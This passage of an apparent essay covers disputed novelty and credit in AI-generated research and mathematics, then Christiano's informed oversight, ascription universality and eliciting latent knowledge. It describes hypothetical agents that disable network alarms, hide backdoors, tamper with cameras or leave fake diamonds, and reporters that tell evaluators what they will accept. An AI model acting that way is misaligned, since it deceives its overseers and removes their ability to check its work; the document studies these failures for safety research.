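Whether this matters depends on what the overseer wants. A funder looking for new ideas has no use for *Semantic Resonance*, however the model came up with it. A university deciding whether somebody has committed plagiarism may need to know more. Sakana AI's researchers defended the AI Scientist by arguing that many of the overlaps were missing citations of a kind common among human authors. There is still no settled definition of plagiarism in research papers written with AI. Northwestern University (2026) describes a commentary, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that May, that weighs several possible definitions. Similar questions arise in disputes over AI mathematics.

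Whether a model reinvented an old method or reworded a paper it remembers also matters for training, even though the proposal could be the same in both cases. Developers can give better search tools to a model that reinvents old methods, but if it has learned to reword papers, rewarding the results will strengthen that habit.

Si and colleagues had already warned in their 2024 paper that the origins of AI-generated contributions were becoming harder to trace, and urged researchers to disclose which models and data sources they had used. Disclosure would help with credit in general, but writing "we used Claude 3.5 Sonnet" would not have led anybody to Lin and colleagues.

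In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas, some human and some AI-generated. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on an idea and wrote a short paper. When experts reviewed the results blind, human ideas scored higher than AI ideas on many measures. Carrying out the ideas revealed faults that reviewers had missed in the proposals. This approach is less useful for detecting copying, because a method borrowed from a good paper may work very well.

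### Novelty checks with 2026 models

Some newer studies still rely on expert impressions. In *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026), six experts rated plans from systems that work in several stages. The average novelty rating was 4.00 out of 5 for plans in AI and 3.20 for plans in chemistry and biotechnology. The study concludes that such systems can reduce plagiarism, but leaves direct searches for sources to future work. High ratings alone can't support that conclusion, because the experts who read *Semantic Resonance* in 2024 also thought it was reasonably novel.

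Automatic scores have a similar weakness when measured against expert ratings. The survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) describes a check that retrieves related papers and compares them with an idea by purpose, mechanism, evaluation and application. Its scores had a correlation of 0.384 with expert ratings of 93 ideas, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation for GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, was 0.385.

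Liu and colleagues avoided expert ratings by creating copies themselves. They had Sonnet 4.6 turn 95 papers into 380 disguised proposals, rewriting each paper in four ways, from a simple change of voice to a complete restructuring with a different theoretical starting point. At most 2 per cent of the six-word sequences in a disguised version could appear in the original. All the papers were published too late to be in the training data of the models doing the checking.

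Each check then compared a proposal with up to 20 papers, including the source. Liu and colleagues repeated the test without the source, since a check that had relied on it should then let the proposal through. They also tested 400 of the ideas that researchers had later published. They ran seven existing checks, six of them with Sonnet 4.6, and their own new check, ClaimNov.

| Check | Copies rejected, source in pool (of 380) | Copies rejected, source removed (of 380) | Later-published ideas rejected |
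|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| AI Scientist, version 1 | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| AI Scientist, version 2 | 362 | 117 | 39.2% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |
| ARC | 85 | 0 | 0.0% |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

Si and colleagues' check caught every copy, but only because it rejected almost everything. Suppose half of all proposals are copies, and the other half are as new as those whose source is missing from the pool. Of the proposals this check rejects, 380 out of 739, or 51 per cent, would be copies, so a rejection would tell the overseer almost nothing. With ClaimNov, the figure would be 95 per cent. (The zeros for ScholarEval partly reflect a pass mark that Liu and colleagues had to choose, because the original system gives scores and no verdict.)

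ClaimNov breaks a proposal into a few claims about its problem, method, resources or results. It looks for similar claims in the pool, rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one, and gives all of this to a stronger model for a verdict. When Liu and colleagues gave the final model the closest abstracts without the breakdown into claims, it rejected 11.8 per cent of the later-published ideas instead of 1.5 per cent. CoI-Agent did about as well as ClaimNov overall, but its final verdict cost roughly four times as much.

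Partial borrowing was harder to trace. Liu and colleagues inserted one contribution from an earlier paper into each of 100 new proposals. ClaimNov correctly passed 91 of them, since the rest of each proposal was new, but it ranked the source paper first in only 25. A standard keyword search ranked it first in 74, partly because these proposals stated the borrowed contribution openly.

These results show that 2026 models can recognise a heavily disguised copy when the source is among 20 papers they are given. The results are little evidence of how well models can find the source themselves, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed pools limit what they can conclude about search. If a search found the source of only half the copies, ClaimNov's detection rate would fall from 97 per cent to about 51 per cent.

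Liu and colleagues suggest that developers could use a check like ClaimNov as a reward in training research agents. That would bring back the problem of Christiano's library, because an agent could also earn the reward with an old idea if the search missed its source.

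## Correct proofs with disputed sources: AI mathematics in 2025 and 2026

Mathematicians' automatic checks for correctness are far more reliable than their automatic checks for novelty. In a proof assistant such as Lean, an author writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks whether every step follows from axioms, definitions and theorems already proved. The overseer therefore does not need to trust the author, whether human or AI.

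After the kernel accepts a proof, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Mismatches are easy to introduce. For example, Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so Lean evaluates 2 − 5 as 0 unless the author chooses another kind of number. An author who forgets this may correctly prove the wrong theorem. But the statement is usually far shorter than the proof, so checking it is much less work.

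A formal proof contains a little information about its origin, because anyone can list the library theorems it uses, but it does not show where the author got an idea. If a model takes an argument from a 2016 paper and rewrites it in Lean, the kernel accepts it just as it would accept a new one. A laboratory that rewarded a model whenever the kernel accepted its proof would be rewarding true theorems, but it would give the model no reason to name its sources.

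Three questions about a proof therefore need different evidence:

| Question | What the overseer has to examine | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Is it true? | The statement and the proof | Anyone with a computer, plus someone who understands the problem |
| Is it new? | The proof and all earlier work | Experts who know the field |
| Who deserves credit? | The proof, earlier work and the record of how people and AI systems found it | Whoever has the record |

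Enough reading will settle whether a proof is new, as with plagiarism in Christiano's library. Credit also depends on how the proof was found, because someone who finds a known proof independently deserves some credit, unlike someone who copies it.

### Erdős problems that somebody had already solved

Paul Erdős posed hundreds of mathematical problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom called this a dramatic misrepresentation. GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems, which the website listed as open only because Bloom did not know of the papers. Weil deleted the post.

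The solutions were correct but not new, and the credit belonged to the papers' authors. The searches were still useful. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, had earlier described a similar find as a success in literature search. GPT-5 had found a solution, about twenty years old, to a problem the catalogue still listed as open.

This was an easy case because GPT-5's output included the references. Anyone who opened the papers could see who had solved the problems, and the mistake was in how a person described the output.

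### Ten new theorems and two older ideas

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced correct solutions to ten open problems, found by an internal version of Astra, its next major model. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of the tokens (the pieces of text a model produces) needed to find them at roughly $2,000. OpenAI's staff used the same model to turn the arguments into a 249-page manuscript, and the model then wrote Lean proofs. Quartz reported that these proofs contained no uses of "sorry", which an author can write in a Lean proof in place of a missing step.

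The theorems were also new. But OpenAI went further and said the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* recounts how specialists compared the proofs with the literature over the following days and found that two of the most exciting ones depended on recent human ideas.

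One of these results lowers the upper limit on how densely equal-sized balls can fill a space with very many dimensions. The proof depends on an argument that the manuscript presented as original. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, recognised it from a 2016 paper he wrote with a collaborator. He accused OpenAI of effectively plagiarising his research and deliberately disregarding earlier work. OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the manuscript.

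The match with the 2016 paper shows that the manuscript should have cited it. As with the matched research proposals, the match can't show that the model copied, and it is weak evidence that anyone at OpenAI left out the citation on purpose.

The other result concerns *groups*, collections of operations that you can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. A group is *sofic* if shuffles of a finite deck of cards can imitate any finite list of its operations to any desired accuracy. The shuffles must combine almost as the operations do, and the shuffles for different operations must send almost every card to different places. Mathematicians had asked since about 2000 whether every group is sofic, and Astra proved that at least one is not. MathWorld's *Soficity Conjecture* identifies the example, which comes from the invertible elements of an algebraic system called the binary Leavitt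 algebra.

Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, was stunned until he read the proof as he would a human one. He and colleagues found that its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. The Rényi Institute in Budapest says the proof relies crucially on results by Gábor Kun, who works there, and on his joint work with Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology. Kun had studied the finite graphs (networks of points and links) that approximate groups with a rigidity condition called Kazhdan's property (T). Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, described Astra's argument as "creative and at the same time elementary".

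So the theorem was new, but its key step combined older ideas, which took some creativity. A single novelty score would hide this. Fournier-Facio thought that the mathematicians at OpenAI had done their best to credit these ideas in the manuscript, but faulted the publicity for leaving them out. OpenAI later reworded the announcement. A reader would have taken the original sentence to mean that the field was stuck, and Fournier-Facio argued that the papers of 2016 and 2019 showed otherwise. One could defend the sentence by saying that nobody had made progress on "the main result" itself.

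The experts who traced these ideas had an advantage over the reviewers who missed the source of the "resonance graph" proposal, because some had written the earlier papers or worked closely with such methods. They also had to understand the proofs. Henry Yuen, a specialist in another of the ten problems, found this difficult. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he complained that the write-up did not explain its new ideas at the start and noted that the Lean proof provided no understanding.

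OpenAI also released a model's narration of its thinking for each solution. The narration may help readers follow an argument, but it is also a model output and does not establish what was in Astra's training data.

### Navier–Stokes: two teams and one rumour

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each, asks whether a smooth flow can break down through *blowup*, in which speeds grow without limit in a finite time. The official problem has four versions, and proving any one of them is enough. A proof of A or B would show that flows stay smooth, while a proof of C or D would show that a flow can blow up under a smooth outside force.

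In September 2026 an internal OpenAI system proved statements C and D of the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches into a long, thin strand, in a fluid that starts at rest and whose energy stays finite. Lean confirmed the proof.

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked privately on related problems for about a year. They used several AI models, including OpenAI's Codex. They proved that solutions of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction), can blow up under a smooth outside force. OpenAI's system solved a version of the Euler problem with no outside force, as a step toward Navier–Stokes.

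The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) sets out both sides' accounts. Together with OpenAI's own, they give this timeline:

| 2026 | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Obtain their Euler result | |
| 22 August | Confirm it in Lean | |
| 28 August | | Starts training a new internal model |
| 1 September | | Hears rumours that two Millennium problems have fallen, and starts its own effort |
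| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI | Asks for details and offers computing power |
| 5 September | | Agents prove Navier–Stokes blowup |
| 6 September | Buckmaster speaks to OpenAI researchers | Finishes the Lean check |
| 7 September | Publish their results, with a statement by Buckmaster | |
| 8 September | | Publishes its proof |

OpenAI acknowledges that the rumour started the effort. If OpenAI's dates are right, the effort was already under way before Buckmaster's message of 3 September. Even a rumour with no mathematics in it was useful, because it suggested that an attempt might succeed. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, reports that OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the millions of dollars.

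### What Buckmaster alleges and what OpenAI denies

Buckmaster questions whether OpenAI followed a research direction it had learned from his unpublished work with Alpöge. The two had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project and, Scientific American reports, had thought their prompts were private. Buckmaster became suspicious when he heard that OpenAI's proof used an outside force. He and Alpöge had chosen that route to the prize problem, and he knew of almost nobody else working on it. He did not think a model would arrive at it within days from the problem statement alone. But he says he does not know whether OpenAI used their data and is not accusing anyone.

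Buckmaster separately alleges that, in the calls on 6 September, Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge left out as an author of a possible paper because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Buckmaster also says that when he threatened to go public, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?" The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that Bubeck denies trying to take away credit for Alpöge's own work and has apologised for one remark, which The Pioneer identifies as the one about Buckmaster's career. Bubeck says that Alpöge's job complicated any authorship of OpenAI's separate proof. The calls were private, and no independent inquiry has publicly settled what the participants said.

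OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before publication. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said that no people or AI systems had searched user data to solve the problem, according to The Next Web. These denials concern direct access. As for training, OpenAI at first wrote that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. It soon went further, saying in a statement reproduced by Smithsonian Magazine that Buckmaster's Codex prompts over the previous two months could not have influenced the system in any way, including through training.

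Two months would include the August breakthrough, the most important period, but not most of the year-long collaboration. The quoted sentence also does not mention Alpöge's prompts. The firmer denial is therefore compatible with the earlier admission, as long as any data that helped came from outside those prompts.

OpenAI also explains the route its agents took. It says it gave all four versions of the problem to separate groups of agents, and versions C and D include an outside force. After about a hundred agents had solved the Euler problem, staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and passed useful findings between groups. The group that found the proof had around 10,000 agents working at once. They could read a stored copy of the internet, and the strategy of using an outside force had already been published.

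Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years developing that strategy. Quanta Magazine reports that both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on their work. This makes comparing the two proofs weaker evidence of whether one drew on the other. Similarities could come from the published papers that both teams used. OpenAI says the proofs differ significantly, which makes direct copying less likely, but a model could have learned something useful from a draft and still produced a different proof.

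### Records that could settle the dispute

Several records would help, and OpenAI has most of them:

| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Staff messages about the rumour | Whether OpenAI knew only that a problem had fallen, or also how |
| Dates of the first runs, and every prompt up to 5 September | Whether anyone steered the agents towards an outside force, and when |
| A log of the pages and files that the agents opened | Whether they read the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, or anything from the pair |
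| The data used to train each version of the model | Whether it included any of the pair's sessions, or material derived from them |
| The pair's drafts, Codex history and account settings | Which ideas they had entered, on what dates, and whether OpenAI could train on them |

OpenAI says it offered to let the pair see all its prompts, but The Pioneer notes that neither the full agent logs nor the material behind OpenAI's investigation is public. The prompts alone would not be enough, because they don't show what a model had already learned. What it could have learned from users also depends on their account settings. Mills reports that OpenAI does not train on enterprise customers' data by default, and that people with personal ChatGPT accounts can opt out.

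Finding none of the pair's work in the training data would rule out training as a route, but finding some would not settle the dispute, since exposure to a draft does not prove that the draft affected the proof. Finding out whether it did would take tools that trace outputs to training data. The Week's *Proof* (2026) quotes the *New York Times* columnist Zeynep Tufekci, who asked whether OpenAI would "even be able to tell".

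Thom has raised the same problem about the soficity result. He and his colleagues had talked to ChatGPT before the August announcement, and he was later struck by OpenAI's detailed knowledge of methods that were neither the most obvious nor the most promising. According to InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a report in The Verge, he asked OpenAI's researchers whether his conversations had become training data. Thom says their answer dealt only with direct access to his chats. He argues that removing a user's name from a conversation leaves the mathematical idea in it, and that only OpenAI has the information to settle the question.

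His suspicion is hard to test from the proof because some of the proof's key ideas were already in his published work with Kun. A company would also find it hard to prove that something had no influence. Thom and Buckmaster can't search OpenAI's training data for particular conversations, but OpenAI could let an independent auditor do so.

Some of the credit for Navier–Stokes does not depend on these records. OpenAI recognises that Buckmaster and Alpöge were the first to solve the Euler problem with an outside force, and it does not intend to claim the Millennium Prize. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, calls Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal, one of the highest prizes in mathematics.

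### What the Fields medallists ask of laboratories

On 11 September, 25 winners of that medal signed a declaration, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Terence Tao's signature was notable because he had long been optimistic about AI in mathematics. Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* reports that Tao had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video only a few months earlier.

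The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems. They object to companies using those problems as benchmarks, because a solution used to be a sign that somebody had gained a new insight, which is what mathematicians want. They also complain that companies often announce results too quickly to write them up properly, isolate the new methods and cite earlier work, which raises questions of attribution and plagiarism. They want AI companies to address these concerns urgently, but they set no specific rules, deadlines or penalties.

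Readable proofs would also make it easier to find out what is new. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) says that AI solutions may be correct and contain important new ideas, yet be so cryptic and needlessly complicated that reading them is miserable. An expert can't recognise a borrowed idea before understanding the step that uses it. Generating the ten August results cost very little, and mathematicians outside OpenAI did most of the work of relating them to the existing literature.

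More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week, but Tim Gowers, another Fields medallist, declined to and explained why in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that standards of proof and understanding have always changed. He pointed out that human mathematicians have also produced arguments too long for any one person to absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which takes up thousands of pages. An AI proof may also take many people to interpret, which Nguyen does not think is necessarily a fault. His reply addresses understanding better than attribution, since a long proof can still cite its sources.

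The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June, is more concrete, calling for disclosure, human responsibility, proper attribution, open science and independent review. Independent reviewers normally read the proof and the literature, but to answer Thom's question they would also need access to the company's training data.

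## A plan whose reasons the overseer cannot follow

A proof checker can confirm a theorem without help from the person or model that found it. Plans are harder to judge, because a plan is good only if its effects are good, and an overseer may see every step without understanding what they will do. Most of Christiano's later examples of informed oversight are of this kind.

In one example, an agent defends a computer network and could earn its reward by disabling the alarms. The overseer might try to prevent this by recording every bit that crosses the network. Christiano pointed out that the recording gives almost no information to an overseer who can't interpret it, because a stream of bits can look harmless and still cause enormous trouble. A 50-megabyte software update contains 400 million bits, and changing a handful of them may be enough to let an intruder in.

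The other example comes from a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. An AI system recommends a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an argument about physics that the people in charge can't follow. They can approve the design and see whether it has good consequences, or reject it. If they reject every such design, they permanently give up a large range of things AI could do for them.

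The physicists in this story at least know there is an argument they can't follow. The network agent's overseer may not realise there is anything to question, because the agent's harmful action may look like routine maintenance.

### Should the overseer reject what it cannot explain?

The sceptical reader who had asked why original art mattered also suggested several simple remedies to Christiano. The first was to refuse to reward anything the overseer didn't understand. This would limit the agent to the overseer's level, but the reader thought that was acceptable because developers could strengthen the overseer later, for instance with AI assistants.

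Christiano had objected that following this rule means giving up actions that work for obscure reasons, and he thought a stronger overseer might not solve the problem. By the time the overseer understands one such action, the agent may also have become more capable, and its best proposals may be even harder to explain. People have taken such actions too, as when doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before pharmacologists worked out how it relieves pain. But this objection shows only that refusing such actions loses something useful. The size of that loss depends on how many useful actions are hard to explain, and on competition. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Christiano called competitive pressure "in some sense, the only reason there's a problem", though he guessed that perhaps a third of the problem would remain without it, since people would still want the benefits of AI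 quickly.

The rule is also unworkable for the network. Every action has some effects that the overseer can't explain, so applying the rule strictly would forbid everything. A rule that forbids only actions that look strange would let the disguised attack through.

The reader then asked why the agent couldn't attach a rationale as a hint for the overseer. Christiano saw two problems. As with the plagiarised essay, the overseer may need evidence against the action, which an agent that wants approval has no reason to supply. The agent may also rely on complicated regularities in its training data that no hint would convey. The first problem is serious but might have a remedy, such as rewarding the agent for disclosing faults or having a second agent argue against the plan. The second is harder, because even a willing agent might be unable to explain its choice.

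The reader suggested that the overseer might not need an explanation if it can see that similar actions have worked before. Christiano replied that the overseer sees only that they appeared to work. If the agent has learned which actions make a network look safe, the overseer would see a long record with no apparent break-ins whether or not any had occurred. Christiano's reply seems right wherever the agent can influence the evidence of success. It is much weaker where the overseer can measure the result independently, as when a bridge carries a known load.

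The reader also wondered whether the agent's advantage was just memory, in which case developers could let the overseer consult the training data. Christiano agreed that this was some reason to think the problem might be solvable, although the overseer might still miss regularities the agent had learned.

The most interesting proposal was for the overseer to imagine that it had thought of the action, and to ask how much it would then approve. The overseer would sometimes approve a plan with bad side effects, but it would make the same mistakes if it planned the action itself. Christiano answered that people who make sophisticated decisions usually understand why those decisions work. They might find a good action by luck or through a very powerful search, but he considered powerful searches dangerous for the same reason as powerful agents.

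Searching through many plans greatly raises the risk of choosing a flawed one. Suppose one plan in a thousand has a flaw that the overseer can't see, and the flaw makes the plan look better than any sound one. An overseer who thinks of a single plan has a 0.1 per cent chance of choosing a flawed one, but an agent that searches 10,000 plans for the highest rating is more than 99.99 per cent certain to find one and will choose it. The agent's plan is just as likely to be flawed if the overseer imagines having thought of it.

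The reader answered part of this well by pointing out that people can deceive themselves in the same way with no AI system involved. A person with an imperfect detector of network attacks might try many defences, find one that happens to fool the detector, and keep using it. Christiano had already conceded that overseers sometimes have to trust an action because similar actions went well before, and that this reintroduces the danger.

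Christiano also acknowledged that he had been making two arguments without always separating them. The first is that an agent can't use its extra knowledge to help if the overseer rewards only what it understands. The second is that if the overseer instead rewards whatever seems to work, the agent may use that knowledge to make things seem to work. Neither argument shows that an agent will behave badly, but together they explain why he wanted a better-informed overseer instead of a stricter one.

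### An overseer who knows whatever the agent knows

Knowing what an agent knows is easier than understanding everything about how it works. Christiano's simple example is *linear regression*, in which a computer finds the straight-line formula that best fits some data. The formula might put the price of a flat at £50,000 plus £3,000 per square metre. Having a computer fit the two numbers is much easier than choosing them by hand, yet Christiano thought that such a formula probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks. The formula consists only of those two numbers, and the user can see both of them and the sales data used to fit them.

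More capable systems may reflect facts that their users have missed. *Towards formalizing universality* gives the example of a program that labels pictures. Its developers choose it because it correctly labels pictures whose labels are known, but before it outputs the label "dog", it may detect a particular curve or draw detailed conclusions about the scene. If the program's success is a reason to believe these intermediate conclusions, the overseer can't ignore them.

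Christiano called his standard *ascription universality*. To ascribe a belief to a system is to treat it as having that belief, and he allowed any reasonable way of doing so. If a chess program plays to win, its moves may imply that a certain line favours Black. If a program outputs 1 for 113,327 and would have output 0 had the number been composite, one can say that the program knows 113,327 is prime. The overseer's own beliefs are the answers it gives to questions. An overseer is universal if its answers are better informed than any beliefs one could reasonably ascribe to a computation slightly less powerful than itself. In the practical version, the overseer may inspect the computation for hints, including a neural network's weights and internal activity.

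"Better informed" can't mean more accurate about everything. Someone who learns that the morning is cloudy will raise their forecast of rain, and on some days it will stay dry. Christiano therefore defined the comparison from the point of view of a third party, such as the developer. Write $E$ for the developer's expectations, $E_B$ for the overseer's and $E_A$ for those ascribed to the agent. The overseer's beliefs *dominate* the agent's if, for every bounded quantity $X$ and every suitably simple fact $\Phi$ about the two sets of beliefs,

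$$E[X \mid \Phi(E_B, E_A)] = E\big[E_B[X] \mid \Phi(E_B, E_A)\big]$$

Suppose the developer learns that the overseer puts the chance of a break-in at 10 per cent and that the agent's computation implies 60 per cent. Under this condition, the developer should still put the chance at 10 per cent. That makes sense only if the overseer has already taken account of whatever led the agent to 60 per cent.

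This would make rewards safe in the following sense. Let the overseer pay its best estimate of U, the real value to the user, and suppose the agent picks plan 1 over plan 2 because plan 1 pays more. Take $X$ to be the difference in value between the plans, and $\Phi$ to be the fact that the overseer rates plan 1 higher. Then

$$E[U_1 - U_2 \mid \Phi] = E\big[E_B[U_1] - E_B[U_2] \mid \Phi\big] > 0$$

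so the developer also expects plan 1 to be better. The result still holds if $\Phi$ includes the fact that the agent's computation implied the opposite. An agent that knew its polished essay was a copy could no longer profit from that knowledge, because the overseer would know it too. The argument assumes that the agent does pick the better-paid plan, which training may not ensure in unfamiliar situations.

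### What the definition leaves open

The word "reasonable" is the least precise part of the definition. A program that prints "yes" to every question correctly answers whether there are infinitely many primes, but it hasn't worked out the answer. Christiano wanted to exclude ascriptions in which the interpreter does the hard part, but he had only examples and no exact rule. One commenter on *Towards formalizing universality* argued that no general rule can recover an imperfectly rational system's beliefs from its outputs, because the interpreter has to decide which outputs to count as mistakes. Christiano replied that he didn't need to find the true beliefs, since a universal overseer has to outdo every reasonable candidate. That reply avoids choosing between interpretations, but it still requires a way to tell which ones are reasonable.

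The standard also depends on who is judging. Another commenter pointed out that if you have thought of a random number, no overseer can be universal from your point of view, because you know something it doesn't. Christiano accepted this and hoped for a better definition. Under the current one, engineers at a company might correctly conclude that a system is universal by their standards while its users, who know other things, disagree.

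Even for the developer, the guarantee concerns what anyone could expect in advance. If an agent proposes a computer design with a working backdoor, a universal overseer should know about the backdoor. But an agent may act on an assumption that the overseer considers silly and turn out to be right. Christiano thought the guarantee was sufficient if nobody would have grounds to expect this. A developer who tests a great many agents might still select one that happens to be right, so Christiano suggested applying the standard to the whole selection process.

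Unfamiliar methods of reasoning worried Christiano more. He described a program that forecasts whether the stock market will rise by filling in a large table of numbers under certain mathematical constraints. One entry is the forecast, and the others may encode accurate information about the world, but nobody has labelled them. To understand that information, the overseer has to work out what each entry refers to, and a good forecasting record gives only indirect evidence of this. Christiano hoped that finding the right labels would take little more work than finding the program itself, but he called this discussion very speculative.

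### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* addresses the same difficulty by studying how to train a model to report what it already knows. Christiano and colleagues imagine the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and moving parts that guards a diamond. Given a camera's view and a proposed sequence of actions, a prediction model predicts what the camera will show. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions with the best-rated prediction.

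Some sequences are far too complicated for people to follow. One may replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video will look perfect. The owner could install more cameras, some watching the others. Christiano and colleagues recommend this but don't want to depend on it. It may fail against a sufficiently sophisticated plan, and they consider it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system meant to guard it.

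The prediction model seems to contain the missing information. If it predicts that the camera will show a diamond because a thief will leave a fake, its calculation must represent the fake somehow. The developers could add a *reporter*, a second output that draws on the same calculation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers truthfully in difficult cases.

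Two different reporters would do well in that training. The *direct translator* converts the model's knowledge into human terms. If the model tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's location and reports whether the diamond is in the vault or in a thief's bag. The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is it still there? | Human simulator: is it still there? |
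|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | A diamond | No | Yes |

Training uses only cases like those in the first two rows, where both reporters match the human answers and so earn the same score. More examples of the same kind would leave them tied. Adding cases like the third row would favour the simulator, because a person who saw only the video would label them "yes". Honest labelling mistakes also favour the simulator. If people mislabel 50 of 10,000 training cases, a perfect direct translator scores 99.5 per cent and a perfect human simulator scores 100.

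### Better training data, and why it may not be enough

The obvious remedy is to get the labels from someone who knows more than the viewer. Christiano and colleagues consider letting a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the results. Suppose the camera has a hundred software weaknesses that people could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while a viewer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulated the viewer would then give the wrong answer.

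A reporter could still pass by simulating a more thorough person, one who checks all hundred weaknesses. It would fail only when the SmartVault used a weakness that people had no concept of, such as an unknown physical effect that corrupts the computer's memory. AI assistants could teach people more science, which would widen the range of cases they can label. But acquiring knowledge by training a model to predict well may take far fewer resources than explaining that knowledge to anyone. For example, training a model to explain why a protein folds as it does may take far more resources than training one only to predict the fold.

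In the most ambitious proposal, people would adopt whatever way of describing the world gave the best predictions. The labellers would then know as much as the model, but the best description might not include the concept of a diamond, so they could predict the video and still be unable to answer the question they cared about. This is the same problem as the table of unlabelled numbers. Christiano and colleagues call the task of matching the model's concepts to human ones *ontology identification*. They also tried to make training prefer the direct translator when the two reporters tie, but found counterexamples to those methods too.

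Their procedure explains why so few proposals survived. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" can defeat it by describing one plausible situation where it would fail. The researchers wanted methods that would work however capable models became, and feared there would be little warning before weaker methods failed. The counterexamples are good evidence that none of the proposals is guaranteed to work, but they don't show how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator.

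### Proofs and experiments from 2026

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized the central worry as a theorem. They represent the agent's environment as a network of variables, with arrows from causes to effects. In their example, an agent answers questions about the weather using measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine affects those measurements, but the developers have no direct record of it, so there is no arrow from sunshine to the reward. They call an agent honest if it accurately reports its beliefs, even about such hidden variables.

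They proved that no training method based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is always correct. The agent may instead learn to predict what the evaluators will accept. Suppose the wind gauge jams after training and always shows "no wind". An honest agent that knows about the fault would estimate the wind from the other measurements, but an agent that has learned to predict evaluations would answer "no wind" if it predicts that the evaluators will trust the gauge.

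The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a guarantee of honesty, so a method that produced honest agents 99 times in 100 would be consistent with it. It applies only to methods that treat equally capable agents alike, so it doesn't rule out methods that examine the agent's internals or favour one kind of internal process. Friedl and colleagues also found conditions under which correct feedback gives an agent an incentive to answer honestly.

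Several researchers have looked for a model's knowledge in its internal activity. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues introduced a method that takes pairs of opposite statements, such as "the diamond is in the vault" and "the diamond is not in the vault", and searches that activity for a pattern that treats one as true and the other as false, without anyone having to label which is which. *MechELK* (2026) points out that the method needs carefully constructed pairs, does worse on reasoning with many steps, and can't distinguish a fact the model is hiding from one it never learned. It proposes instead measuring how much particular internal features causally contribute to the knowledge a model expresses.

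That should help exclude patterns that only happen to accompany the truth. It may not exclude a human simulator, though, because a simulator's answers depend on the feature that represents what people would believe. A causal test of those answers could pick out that feature and miss the one that represents where the diamond is.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the 2021 report, has also considered a method that doesn't involve asking the model anything. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes an optional part of ARC's programme, a tool for determining whether outputs look good "for the right reasons". In the vault, the predicted video normally shows a diamond because there is a diamond in front of the camera. If the model predicted the same picture through a different internal route, the tool would flag the plan, and nobody would need to translate the model's concepts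 first. An unusual route could also have a harmless cause, such as someone having just cleaned the lens, so the developers would still have to decide which flagged plans to take seriously.

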